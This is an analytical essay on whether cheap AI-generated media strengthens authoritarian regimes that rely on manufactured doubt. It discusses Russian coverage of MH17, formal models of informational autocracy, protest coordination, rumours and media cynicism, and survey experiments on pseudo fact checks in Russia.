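# Whether cheap synthetic media strengthens regimes that govern by manufacturing doubt

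## What it means to govern by manufacturing doubt

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to leave people unsure what is true, whether or not they believe the official account. Tobacco companies manufactured doubt about the link between smoking and disease, and some authoritarian governments do the same with questions such as who gave an order or who fired a missile. Citizens who can't tell who was responsible have nobody in particular to blame, and so less reason to protest. Synthetic media (text, images, audio or video generated or altered by AI) has made the material for such campaigns very cheap to produce. Whether that helps these governments depends on how the strategy works. A well-documented example of the strategy predates synthetic media.

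### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and killed all 298 people on board. The plane was flying over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon in 2015 as a Buk surface-to-air missile, and a year later a Dutch-led inquiry concluded that the launcher had come from Russia, fired from separatist-held farmland and gone back (Toal and O'Loughlin, *Why Did MH17 Crash?*, 2018). In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing and for the added suffering that its denials and obstruction of the investigations had caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands in *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The judges counted spreading disinformation as part of that "inhumane treatment", Dutch News reported in *European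 rights court finds Russia responsible for MH17* (2025).

Toal and O'Loughlin reviewed a week of evening news on Channel One, Russia's most watched channel, whose board the government controls. On the first night, a correspondent relayed the separatists' claim that a Ukrainian Su-25 jet had shot the airliner down. In the analysis that followed, the channel instead implicated Ukrainian missiles, saying that Ukraine had moved Buks into the region and that its army had accidentally hit a Russian airliner in 2001. The channel also suggested that the real target was Vladimir Putin's plane. In an eight-minute segment the next evening, it asked who benefited from the crash and found "an American signature".

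On 21 July the Defence Ministry presented two theories to the international press at one briefing. It used satellite pictures to suggest that a Ukrainian missile was responsible, and radar data to suggest that a Ukrainian jet was. An expert on that night's news combined the two, saying that the missile had damaged the airliner and the jets had finished it off. In its follow-up coverage Channel One called the ministry's evidence "irrefutable", but also told viewers it was too early for unambiguous conclusions.

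In November 2014, Channel One broadcast a black-and-white picture, supposedly from a foreign spy satellite, of a fighter jet firing on flight MH17. Bloggers exposed it as fake almost at once, as The Moscow Times reported in *State Television's Claim of "Proof" in MH17 Case Quickly Debunked as Fake* (2014). The channel got the picture from the Russian Union of Engineers, which got it from a man who had found it online and sent it in to have its authenticity checked. Five years later the channel's director, Konstantin Ernst, called the broadcast a mistake. But in The Moscow Times' *Airing Fake MH17 Image Was a 'Mistake,' Russian State TV Chief Admits* (2019), he also dismissed the Dutch findings as unprofessional and said that justice, democracy and "the complete truth" exist nowhere in the world.

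Paul and Matthews (2016) gave this style its usual name in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They listed its features as a high volume of messages over many channels, speed and constant repetition, no regard for truth, and no commitment to consistency. Their explanation of why it works has two contrasting parts, which Paul sets out in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016). The first is that sheer volume persuades people, and that a story they hear first is hard to dislodge. The second is that when most sources deserve distrust, people will discount the few reliable ones as well, which can happen even if nobody believes the propaganda.

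Many Russians believed at least a large part of the official account. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, questioned 1,501 people in big cities that July. According to RFE/RL's *Majority In Russia Believe Malaysian Jet Shot Down By Ukrainians*, 46 percent said a Ukrainian missile had brought the plane down, 36 percent said a Ukrainian military plane had, and 3 percent blamed the separatists. The two larger groups may overlap because respondents could choose more than one answer, according to The Week's *Poll*. The official versions contradicted one another about the weapon but agreed that Ukraine was responsible, and many people seem to have believed that part.

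Toal and O'Loughlin found something similar when they surveyed south-eastern Ukraine, Crimea and three Russian-supported breakaway territories in December 2014. People's television habits explained whom they blamed better than any other factor did. People also choose channels that suit their existing views, so the survey cannot show how much of the blame the broadcasts created. But these results are hard to reconcile with a campaign that only left everybody confused.

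### Four aims, and how to tell them apart

A government that broadcasts heavily after a disaster may have any of several aims, and the MH17 coverage shows why it is risky to infer the aim from the broadcasts alone. Evidence of each aim should appear both in what the government puts out and in how it affects the audience.

| Aim | What the government puts out | What changes in the audience |
|---|---|---|
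| Persuade | One consistent account, with evidence to back it | People repeat the account and name the same culprit |
| Distract | Material on other subjects, in bursts that coincide with the bad news | Attention to the event falls, while opinions about it stay as they were |
| Create doubt | Several incompatible accounts of the same event, and attacks on the honesty of every source | More people say that nobody can know, and independent outlets lose trust along with state ones |
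| Show power | Claims too crude to convince anyone, repeated openly in the state's own name | People disbelieve the claims but think the government stronger and protest more dangerous |

Distraction often works through flooding, which buries unwelcome information under a large volume of other material instead of deleting it. China's fabricated social media posts are the best-known case. In the research review *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) distinguishes suppressing information from producing it, then shows how the two overlap. Flooding can hide a story as effectively as censorship, and disinformation can silence people indirectly if they lose trust in everything they read and stop paying attention.

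The MH17 campaign aimed at doubt according to the middle column of the table, but it achieved a good deal of persuasion according to the right-hand column. The same broadcast may convince a loyal viewer that Ukraine was responsible and leave a wavering one feeling that the facts will never come out. Toal and O'Loughlin make much the same distinction, between a counter-story that names a culprit and one that spreads blame so widely that nobody can tell who did it. The Defence Ministry's press conference had elements of both.

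### The theory of informational autocracy

The most developed theory of how such governments survive comes from the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. They use the term informational autocracy for a dictatorship that lasts mainly by convincing the public that its leader is competent, with little open violence. Their examples include Putin's Russia, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore.

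Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, set the theory out as a game. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. Only the ruler and a small informed elite, people with access to independent media, know which. The economy does well or badly, partly by luck, but it does well more often under a competent ruler. Ordinary citizens can observe neither the ruler's quality nor the size of the national income, and have three signals to go on:

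- Their own living standards.
- State propaganda, which either convinces or falls flat. A competent ruler can demonstrate competence at no cost. An incompetent one has to pay to fake it, and the fake may fail.
- Messages from the elite. The elite can keep quiet about a bad ruler, but by assumption it cannot make a good ruler look bad.

An incompetent ruler can use money that would otherwise support living standards to pay for more convincing propaganda, censorship of independent media, rewards that keep the elite quiet, and police to put down an uprising. The basic version of the model leaves out the police and divides national income *Y* into *Y = C + P + X + R*, where *C* is what citizens consume and *P*, *X* and *R* are spending on propaganda, censorship and rewards. Spending on concealment lowers consumption, and low consumption is itself a sign of incompetence.

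Citizens revolt when they expect to be better off under a new ruler, even after the cost of the revolt. Let *q* be the chance that a new ruler is competent, *β* the value to citizens of having a competent ruler, and *K* the cost of a revolt. A revolt is then worth *βq − K*, while keeping the present ruler is worth *β* times the probability, given all three signals, that this ruler is competent. The ruler therefore survives as long as that probability is at least *q − K/β*. If half of all possible rulers are competent and a revolt costs a fifth of what a competent ruler is worth, citizens will tolerate any ruler they think is at least 30 percent likely to be competent. One piece of propaganda that fails to convince, or one message from the elite that gets past the censor, reduces the probability to zero, and the ruler falls.

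An incompetent ruler stays in power by passing for a competent one who has had bad luck. In a bad year, a competent ruler gives the public all of a small income. In a good year, an incompetent ruler can give the public the same small amount and spend the difference on propaganda and on either censorship or rewards for the elite. If the concealment succeeds, citizens cannot tell the two cases apart. But it works only while that difference is modest compared with what it costs to fake competence. If citizens know that an incompetent ruler could easily afford convincing propaganda, they will treat it as weak evidence of competence and revolt whenever living standards are low.

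In the model, a fall in the price of convincing propaganda at first raises an incompetent ruler's chance of survival. If the price falls far enough, propaganda stops reassuring citizens and can no longer hide the ruler's incompetence. So even in a theory built on persuasion, cheaper fabrication does not always help dictators.

Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue in *A theory of informational autocracy* that informational autocracy replaces openly violent dictatorship once the informed elite is large enough, and gives way to democracy when there are too many informed people to bribe or censor.

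*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) covers leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. The share with more than ten political killings a year under their rule fell from 62 percent of those who started in the 1980s to 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. The share of non-democracies with an official ideology also fell, from 42 percent in 1983 to around 20 percent in the following two decades. In speeches by five informational autocrats, including Putin, words related to violence made up 0.51 percent of the total, which is closer to the 0.65 percent for democratic leaders than to the 1.41 percent for openly violent dictators.

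The theory predicts less violence, but international pressure or the end of the Cold War could also explain it, and Guriev and Treisman allow for both. Their opinion data provide a closer test. If rulers survive by deceiving the general public but not the elite, the elite should approve of them less and notice censorship more. Guriev and Treisman used university education as a proxy for elite membership and found both patterns in 2006 to 2017 data from the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. Graduates approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in the strongest democracies. Graduates and others agreed on how free the press was where it was free, but under the heaviest censorship, graduates were almost 8 percentage points less likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom.

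A degree is a rough proxy for inside knowledge, and graduates may dislike autocrats for other reasons. But they reported higher satisfaction with life than other people did, so they were not simply discontented. The gap over press freedom is harder to attribute to preference, because the question was factual. It is less clear that propaganda replaces violence. Talgatova cites recent work by Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, who argue that the two tend to rise together.

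MH17 fits this theory badly. In the model, propaganda that viewers see through is fatal to a ruler, because a competent one would never have needed to fake anything. Yet Guriev and Treisman cite a survey from early 2015, a few months after the satellite picture, that used an indirect technique to draw out sincere answers and put Putin's approval at around 80 percent. One possible reply is that few viewers heard about the exposure, since 69 percent of Russians in a Levada poll they also cite got their national news mostly from state television. But only 21 percent thought that television gave a full and objective picture. Another 46 percent thought they could extract useful information from it, so they kept watching even though they knew it was slanted.

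A ruler can also survive exposure by spreading doubt. Guriev and Treisman's model treats a critical message from the elite as proof that the ruler is incompetent, because it assumes that nobody can smear a competent one. If citizens instead suspect that independent outlets lie for their own ends, a true report of incompetence is no longer proof, and a ruler who can spread that suspicion has less need to censor or bribe. In this respect, doubt adds to their theory another thing a ruler can spend on, and several formal models now identify when that spending benefits the ruler.

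The theory that rulers govern by persuasion partly competes with the theory that they govern by manufacturing doubt. When citizens distrust all media, they distrust state media too, which hurts a ruler who depends on a reputation for competence. Persuasion should lead citizens to sincerely approve of the leader, while doubt should lead them to give up on finding out what is true.

### What AI has made cheap by 2026

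A forger in 2014 had to paste an airliner and a fighter onto a satellite photograph, and did it badly. By 2026 anyone can generate a better picture from a one-sentence prompt. It has also become cheaper to translate text and to invent personas, the fictitious people that covert accounts pose as. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was already finding all of these uses in 2024. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* describes an Israeli operation that used AI to write articles, comments and biographies for its fake accounts. More recently, *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Graphika, a company that tracks such campaigns, concluded that their sponsors have handed the creation of content and personas over to AI tools.

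Getting people's attention is still difficult, and Graphika found that the AI-assisted campaigns on public record reach few real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a single batch of AI-generated posts, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and concludes that the use of AI probably did not explain the difference. The work has shifted from producing content to distributing it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a group of accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They had uploaded a document to ChatGPT about setting up accounts that platforms would fail to detect. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a vendor's analysis of Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, likewise finds that they used AI more for translation, visuals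 and passing as human than for posting in volume.

These findings come only from operations that were caught, and most of those were covert campaigns that had to find an audience abroad. A government broadcasting at home may already have one. Channel One, for example, had the largest audience in Russia when it aired its satellite picture. A domestic broadcaster may still lack credibility, and AI does not supply that either. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that the people running them still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". That problem is as serious as ever for a government that wants to persuade. But a government that only wants its citizens to give up on finding out what happened does not need them to believe its fakes, as long as the fakes lower their trust in everyone else.

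## How doubt can protect a ruler: the theoretical models

A fake that nobody believes can still make a genuine recording less convincing, and Bayes's rule shows by how much. Suppose word spreads that police have killed a protester, and a citizen thinks there is a 30 percent chance it is true. A video then appears that seems to show the killing. If the police did kill the protester, there was an 80 percent chance that such a video would appear. How much the video should raise the citizen's belief then depends on how likely it was to appear if they did not.

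When convincing fakes are rare, the chance of a video appearing without a killing might be 2 percent. The probability that there was a killing and a video appears is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The probability that there was no killing but a video appears anyway is 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.014. After seeing a video, the citizen's belief that the killing happened is 0.24 divided by the sum of the two, or about 94 percent. If fakes are common and the chance is 40 percent instead, the second probability rises to 0.28 and the citizen's belief is only about 46 percent. Belief is lower even if the video is genuine and nobody has argued that the police are innocent.

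*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, defines the force of a piece of evidence as the ratio between its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. In this example, the ratio is 40 when fakes are rare and 2 when they are common. At a ratio of 1, the video would carry no information, and the citizen's estimate would stay at 30 percent.

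Suppose a citizen is already 70 percent sure that the police are guilty and then sees footage that seems to clear them. The footage has an 80 percent chance of appearing if they are innocent. If they are guilty, the chance is again 2 percent when fakes are rare and 40 percent when fakes are common. The citizen's belief in their guilt falls to about 6 percent when fakes are rare, but only to about 54 percent when fakes are common.

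When fakes are common, evidence is less convincing and people rely more on what they already believed. If two citizens each protest whenever they think the government is more likely guilty than not, the one who started out trusting it stays home and the one who presumed it guilty protests. Doubt therefore helps a ruler only where people start out trusting the authorities or do nothing until they are sure. It hurts a government that most citizens presume guilty, because that government can't clear itself even when it is innocent.

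Common fakes also do not make the first citizen less suspicious on average. If no video appears, the citizen's belief in the killing drops to about 8 percent when fakes are rare but only to 12.5 percent when they are common. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, that belief averages 30 percent either way. Common fakes help the ruler by keeping it from ever reaching 94 percent.

Several recordings can make up for the weakness of one. *Phantom Evidence* points out that the ratios multiply when observations are independent, so three clips with a ratio of 2 count as much as one with a ratio of 8, which would take the first citizen to 77 percent. But independence is a strong assumption, because somebody who can fake one angle of a shooting can probably fake three.

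The calculation also uses the citizen's own estimate of how common fakes are, which may be very wrong. A ruler can gain when that estimate rises, even if nobody has faked anything.

### Protest as a coordination problem

Even a citizen who is certain that the police are guilty may stay at home. People who join a failed protest risk prison, and a protest fails if too few people come. Each person therefore has to guess whether enough others will join. A ruler who can influence that guess may survive without improving anybody's opinion of the government.

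*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) models this as a game. A regime's strength, *θ*, is the share of the population it can withstand, so a regime with a strength of 0.6 falls if more than 60 percent of citizens act against it. If everyone knew that figure, two outcomes would be possible, because citizens could all protest or all stay at home, depending on what they expected others to do. In the model, nobody knows it. Each citizen gets a slightly different, noisy impression of the regime's strength from the media, which is enough to leave only one possible outcome.

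Citizens act when they think the chance of success is at least *p*, which depends on the penalties for failure and the rewards of success. If the regime cannot manipulate information, it falls whenever its strength is below 1 − *p*. For example, if people need only a 25 percent chance of success, the regime must be able to withstand action by three-quarters of the population to survive.

Edmond then lets the regime, which knows its own strength *θ*, spend resources to look stronger. A citizen's impression becomes *x = θ + a + ε*, where *a* is the exaggeration and *ε* is that citizen's own random error. Citizens know that regimes do this, which is called signal-jamming, and the obvious response would be to subtract the exaggeration. In standard models of workers who try to impress an employer, all workers exaggerate by the same amount, so the employer subtracts it and their effort is wasted.

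Citizens in Edmond's model, by contrast, can't correct for the regime's exaggeration. Regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, so nobody knows how much to subtract. Citizens also can't pool their impressions, which together would reveal the truth.

The exaggeration works best when citizens receive a lot of precise information. Their impressions then cluster tightly around the average, so a small upward push can move many people past the point at which they give up on protesting. As precision increases without limit, every regime with strength above zero survives.

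Manipulation fails if citizens are perfectly coordinated, or if all regimes exaggerate equally. It can also bring down regimes that would have survived without it, when information is very imprecise and each extra bit of exaggeration takes more resources than the last. These regimes would be better off if they could credibly promise not to manipulate, but nobody would believe them.

The number of media outlets therefore matters less than who controls them. In the range where more information helps a regime, making that information more reliable, meaning harder for the regime to distort, hurts it. Edmond finds that a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage increase in the amount of information. His historical example is Nazi Germany, which controlled radio almost totally and subsidised cheap sets. By 1939, 70 percent of German households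 had a radio.

In Edmond's numerical examples, the regime still gained from manipulation even when citizens also had honest outlets it could not influence.

A regime that exaggerates its strength is persuading more than creating doubt. One of Edmond's extensions comes closer to manufactured doubt. In it, the regime can't shift citizens' average impression of its strength, but it can spend resources to make their impressions noisier or sharper. A surviving regime adds noise if it is weak enough that more than half the citizens would act against it, because some of them will then overestimate its strength. A stronger regime spends resources to make its strength clearer. As in the police example, confusion helps a ruler whom clear information would hurt.

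### Why a doubtful rumour can still mobilise people

In Edmond's model, citizens never talk to each other. *The Power of Whispers* (Chen, Lu and Suen, 2014) lets them talk and examines what happens when everyone hears a rumour that may be false. One of its cases resembles the police example. At the start of Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution in 1989, a false rumour that police had killed a 19-year-old student brought many hesitant people into the streets, and the regime collapsed within days.

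In the model, each citizen again has a private impression of the regime's strength. Everyone then hears the same rumour, which has a known chance of reflecting the truth and is otherwise noise. People find the rumour more credible the closer it is to their own impression. A wild rumour that the regime is about to collapse contradicts almost everyone's impression, so they ignore it. If people don't share their views, any rumour sways them less than it would if they fully trusted it.

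Chen and colleagues then pair the citizens off and have each say whether they believe the rumour. When the rumour is bad for the regime, some people will revolt whatever their partner says, some will stay at home whatever their partner says, and a swing group will revolt only if their partner believes the rumour. Most of the swing group meet a believer and join in if the rumour is close to the truth, but meet a doubter and stay at home if it is far from the truth. Conversation therefore strengthens moderate rumours against the regime and weakens extreme ones.

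A regime that would survive a piece of fully trusted news sometimes falls to a rumour with the same content. When people have doubts about a rumour, hearing someone else say "I believe it" gives them new evidence, because it means that this person's private impression is also close to the rumour. If everybody already trusts the news, people learn nothing from hearing others agree. The result requires private impressions to be fairly accurate, and people to be neither too quick nor too slow to say that they believe something.

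This matters for any theory in which doubt makes people passive. In Chen and colleagues' model, uncertainty gives citizens a reason to consult one another, which may make them more willing to act. Doubt protects a ruler in this model only if it also keeps people from consulting one another, either because they expect to learn nothing or because they are afraid to ask.

Censorship is an imperfect alternative. If citizens know that the regime blocks every unfavourable rumour, they take silence as a sign that it has blocked one. Blocking the most dangerous rumours still helps the regime, but blocking mild or absurd ones hurts it, because people react more strongly to the silence than they would have to the rumour.

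The finding about extreme rumours has some support from recent practice. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI-made political content in Taiwan and India, found that deceptive portrayals had to fit what people already thought or found plausible. Deepfakes appeared mostly in short periods when perceptions were contested and changing fast, such as media blackouts before elections and border skirmishes.

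### Lies that discredit everyone

These models don't explain why a government would tell a lie that it expects people to see through, like some of the Russian claims about flight MH17. Alexei Zakharov suggests that a media outlet may lie to persuade people that its competitors are lying too, an explanation that Sonin (2025) discusses in *The Reverse Cargo Cult*.

The argument depends on media cynicism, the belief that all news outlets serve their own interests. A sceptic who catches one outlet lying thinks less of that outlet and may trust its competitor more, whereas a cynic concludes that all outlets are the same.

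Zakharov's model has a state outlet and an opposition outlet, each equally likely to be principled or self-serving. A principled outlet reports the truth. A self-serving state outlet may lie to make the ruler look stronger, and a self-serving opposition outlet may lie to make the ruler look weaker. Zakharov measures cynicism by *ρ*, the correlation between the outlets' types. If one outlet turns out to be self-serving, the public puts the chance that the other is too at (1 + *ρ*)/2, which is 50 percent when *ρ* is 0 and 75 percent when it is 0.5.

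The ruler is weak, normal or strong. The probability of a normal ruler is *β*, and the other two types are equally likely. An outlet can lie by one step, for example by calling a normal ruler strong, and the public recognises such a lie with probability *r₁*. It can also lie egregiously by calling a weak ruler strong. The public always recognises an egregious lie, but does not learn the ruler's true type.

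Suppose the state outlet calls the ruler strong, the opposition outlet calls the ruler weak, and the public can see that the state outlet is lying. The ruler may be weak, in which case the state outlet is lying egregiously and the opposition outlet is telling the truth. Or the ruler may be normal, in which case both outlets are stretching the truth and only the state outlet got caught. The more cynical the public is, the more plausible it finds the second explanation. Even though the public sees through the state outlet's lie, the lie makes the opposition's true report less believable.

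In the equilibrium where self-serving outlets also lie about a normal ruler, the probability that a self-serving state outlet lies egregiously about a weak one is:

q₂ = min{1, r₁(1 + ρ)(1 − β + βr₁ − βr₁ρ) / [(1 − β)(1 + r₁ − ρ + r₁ρ)]}

With *β* and *r₁* both at 0.5, the probability is 0.25 when *ρ* is −0.5, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.75 when it is 0.5. A negative *ρ* describes a public that assumes that if one side lies, the other must be honest. When the public is cynical enough and good enough at spotting small lies, the state outlet lies egregiously every time.

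In the same example, the ruler gains from an egregious lie even when the public catches it. If the state outlet admitted that the ruler was weak, the public would see no chance that the ruler was normal. If the outlet lied egregiously half the time, whatever the level of cynicism, the public would still give the ruler some chance of being normal after catching the lie: 20 percent if *ρ* were −0.5, 33 percent if it were 0, and 43 percent if it were 0.5. But cynicism makes the lie more rewarding, so the outlet tells it more often when cynicism is higher. The public allows for that, and the chance settles at 33 percent at all three levels.

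An exposed lie can help the ruler here because Zakharov's opposition outlet, unlike the critics in Guriev and Treisman's model, can lie too.

However, Zakharov's model takes cynicism as given. It shows how a ruler can exploit a cynical public, but not how the public became cynical or whether repeated lying would make it more so. This is a serious gap in predicting the effects of many fakes, since they might change *ρ*.

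Sonin's own model applies similar reasoning to politicians in different countries. Its title reverses an old story about islanders who built a wooden aeroplane and waited for it to bring them goods. In the reversed version, people who know their own plane is wooden conclude that everyone else's is too. Soviet elections had one candidate per seat and official results of 99.9 percent. Voters knew these elections were a farce, and in Sonin's account they inferred that elections abroad were too.

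Sonin's father saw another example at the American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959. The Americans displayed a "typical" kitchen with a dishwasher and an electric juicer. The exhibition also included "typical" Soviet appliances, which many visitors had never seen. Sonin's father and many others knew the Soviet display was fake and assumed the American one was too.

In the model, citizens know that things have gone badly at home and must decide whether to replace their leader. The leader tells them that things have gone well. They recognise the lie and trust politicians in general less. When a foreign politician then describes how well things are going abroad, they discount the claim. They conclude that politicians everywhere are probably incompetent and that a new leader would be no better.

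Suppose, for example, that either 80 percent or 20 percent of all politicians are honest, and that citizens think the two equally likely. They would give a foreign leader a 50 percent chance of being honest. If their own leader told an obvious lie, they would lower that estimate to 32 percent. If their leader admitted the failure instead, they would raise it to 68 percent.

The lie weakens the effect of good news from abroad but doesn't cancel it. If citizens were ready to dismiss their leader and what they would lose by doing so is fixed, the good news still leads them to do it. Lying helps the leader when that loss is uncertain, because slightly lower hopes for a successor may then be enough to make citizens keep the leader.

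The mechanism also requires citizens to have no independent information about life abroad and to believe that foreign politicians are broadly like their own. Sonin's evidence for that belief is indirect. Authoritarian media put a lot of effort into telling audiences how bad things are in other countries, which Sonin thinks would be pointless if those audiences saw no resemblance between foreign politicians and their own. But such coverage could also be meant to distract people from problems at home, so it doesn't prove that they hold the belief.

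Sonin extends the argument to whataboutism, the practice of answering an accusation by accusing the accuser of something equally bad. In the model, this works by making the accuser less trustworthy, even if the reply has nothing to do with the original charge. A candidate in a democratic debate can also benefit from answering a damaging truth with a wild and obvious lie, because voters decide that all politicians lie and the truth does less damage.

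### Absurdity as a show of strength

A rival theory holds that crude propaganda works mainly by intimidating people, not by changing what they believe about the facts. Under this theory, a government that makes everyone sit through messages that convince nobody demonstrates that it has the resources and organisation to do so, and that resistance would be dangerous. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, gives the example of China's main television news programme, which the state broadcasts to the whole nation at seven every evening even though many people dislike and ridicule it.

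Huang tested the theory on 598 people in China, recruited online in April 2016. Some read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, a vitriolic editorial against a government critic or an implausible report about the popularity of a television gala, while a control group read nothing. Taken together, the readers thought worse of the country and its government than the control group did. They were also about 7 points less willing to protest on a 100-point scale.

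The signalling theory predicts that combination, which is hard to explain as persuasion. The combination is weaker evidence against the theories of cynicism. The published results don't measure how powerful participants thought the state was or how far they trusted other news sources, so readers may have been intimidated, or they may have concluded that politics was hopeless. Huang also warns that the strategy hurts the government in the long term, because it leaves the government more disliked if its power ever falters.

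*A Theory of Autocratic Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023) explains when a ruler would choose absurd propaganda. Where elections impose some real constraint, rulers need public support, so their media have to earn credibility by admitting some bad news and policy failures. Carter and Carter call this "honest propaganda". Where elections impose no constraint, rulers use absurd propaganda to tell citizens that the regime does not need their support because it rules by force.

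The two readings of an absurd lie lead to different predictions. If the lie works by spreading cynicism, it should reduce trust in independent outlets and be of little use where there are none. If it works by signaling power, it should make the state look stronger even where no independent outlets exist.

### Which assumptions cheap fakes would change

None of these models deals with AI, so applying them to cheap fakes requires inference. Fakes could change several of the models' assumptions at once, and those changes often have opposing effects.

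In Edmond's model, cheap fakes would help a regime by lowering the cost of looking strong, but hurt it by making citizens' information less precise. The two effects can be roughly compared in the version where each unit of exaggeration costs the same. Suppose citizens need an even chance of success before they act, so that without manipulation any regime with a strength below 0.5 falls. With a unit cost of 1 and a precision of 100, that threshold drops to about 0.27. Halving the cost lowers it to about 0.17, but if precision then falls to 25, it returns to 0.27. Precision has to fall to a quarter to cancel out a halving of the cost, so the regime benefits unless fakes make information much less precise.

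That comparison assumes that only the regime can manipulate. But *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) finds that strong propaganda capabilities are coming within reach of small organisations and even individuals with ordinary computers. Edmond extends the model to include an organised opposition that tries to make the regime look weak. The regime still benefits if information is precise enough and its costs are lower than the opposition's, but it benefits less than it would without an opposition. If the two sides' costs are equal, their efforts cancel out exactly for every regime that survives. States have long had studios and broadcasters that their opponents lacked, so a technology that makes production cheap for everyone probably narrows the gap, though less so in distribution, where a state broadcaster keeps its advantage.

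Cheap fakes could help opponents most when a regime is close to falling. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model a contest in which both sides know the regime's true strength. A regime on the brink of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, because surviving in that state is worth almost nothing to it. The opposition does spend, and spends more when its costs are lower relative to what it would gain. Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens take what they see at face value, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the power of propaganda. Citizens who have learned to expect fakes would presumably discount both sides.

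For rumours, the result depends on the assumed chance that a rumour reflects the truth. Chen and colleagues find that conversation has the most effect when that chance is neither high nor low. If people already trust most of what they hear, a moderate number of fakes could therefore make their conversations more useful and leave the regime more exposed. If fakes become so common that almost every rumour is noise, a friend's opinion of a rumour tells them little, and the regime is safer. A ruler who wants to prevent protest by spreading doubt would have to push the chance that a rumour reflects the truth well below the middle of the range.

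Fakes would affect two parameters in Zakharov's model. Convincing fakes make small lies harder to spot, which lowers *r₁* and reduces the need for egregious lies, because an outlet can get away with small ones. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.5, the probability of an egregious lie is 95 percent if the public spots three-quarters of small lies, 75 percent if it spots half, and 48 percent if it spots a quarter. But if people come to think that anyone can fake anything, one side's exposed fake may count more heavily against the other side, which raises *ρ* and encourages egregious lies. If the public initially spots half of small lies and has no cynicism, lowering *r₁* to 0.25 and raising *ρ* to 0.5 changes the probability of an egregious lie only from 50 percent to 48. State media could therefore tell egregious lies about as often as before, even if fakes became much harder to detect.

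The model also assumes that the public always recognises an egregious lie. A convincing enough fake would make that assumption false, and the state could then benefit from simple deception as well.

Sonin's mechanism works only if the public has no independent view of life abroad, which the internet and foreign travel have made rarer than it was in 1959. Cheap fakes could partly restore that ignorance without censorship. A citizen who can't tell a real video of a foreign supermarket from a generated one is nearly as uninformed as a visitor to the American kitchen exhibit was in 1959. Citizens would still find it hard to dismiss what a relative who has lived abroad tells them.

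The signalling theory may be the least affected. If a message impresses people because it was expensive to make, cheap production weakens it, and an opponent with a laptop could imitate it. But in Huang's example the state shows its power by putting a dull programme in front of the whole country every night, and AI doesn't make that ability more common. For Carter and Carter, the signal is that the ruler doesn't care whether anyone believes the message. Realistic fakes could even weaken that signal, because a government that works to deceive people convincingly appears to need their support.

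## Do people living under such regimes doubt, or do they believe?

Researchers have looked for signs of persuasion and doubt in Russia, Syria and Turkey, where each should have a different effect on whom citizens blame and which outlets they trust. Their evidence comes from written news posts, ordinary television broadcasts, surveys and long interviews, and none of it involves AI-made material. It can therefore show whether doubt affects people under these governments, but not whether AI would strengthen the effect.

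### Fact checks as propaganda

In 2022 a Russian pensioner told interviewers that reports of Russian soldiers killing civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha were fake. He was unsure of the town's name but certain that somebody had arranged the bodies for the camera. He was repeating a claim from pseudo fact checking, state propaganda that imitates fact checks to label inconvenient reports as fake. RT, Russia's international broadcaster, opened a website section of this kind in 2017, and the format spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian television has run shows such as *Anti-Fake*. A network called War on Fakes publishes similar material in several languages on websites and the messaging app Telegram.

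Maxim Alyukov of King's College London and Margarita Zavadskaya of the University of Helsinki tested how this format affects readers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,949 Russians online between 26 September and 2 October 2023. Everyone read a post from an invented Telegram channel, Our Town, about either a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia. Some read a pro-government version, which blamed Ukrainian air defence for the destruction or played down inflation. Others read a critical version, which blamed the Russian government or stressed how fast prices were rising.

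Part of each group then read a second post that called the first one fake. Those who had read critical news saw a pro-government debunking in the style of War on Fakes, and those who had read friendly news saw an anti-government one in the style of Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact checker. Participants rated how credible the news was and how much they trusted the media. They also rated their agreement with statements that Russia, Ukraine or the West was responsible for the war, and with a statement that the conflict was too complicated to name a culprit.

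The debunkings lowered the credibility of the posts they attacked by 0.25 on average, on a scale only a few points wide. The drop was 0.47 when a pro-government post debunked critical news about the missile attack, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for the other three combinations. Alyukov and Zavadskaya suspect that this debunking was more effective because it treated criticism of the attack as an insult to Russia. But anti-government debunkings also lowered the credibility of pro-government news, so the format can help either side.

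People who read a debunking also agreed more strongly that the war was too complicated to say who was to blame. The average shift was 0.15 on a scale from −2 to 2, and it came mainly from the posts about the war. Debunkings from both sides contributed. The effect for each side narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the combined effect passed it. An independent fact checker who corrects a government lie may therefore also make some readers more willing to say that the truth cannot be known.

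The shift appeared only among critics of the government, whichever way Alyukov and Zavadskaya identified them. It was 0.43 among people critical of the ruling party United Russia, 0.36 among people critical of Putin, 0.33 among people who supported no party in parliament, and 0.27 among people who distrusted television.

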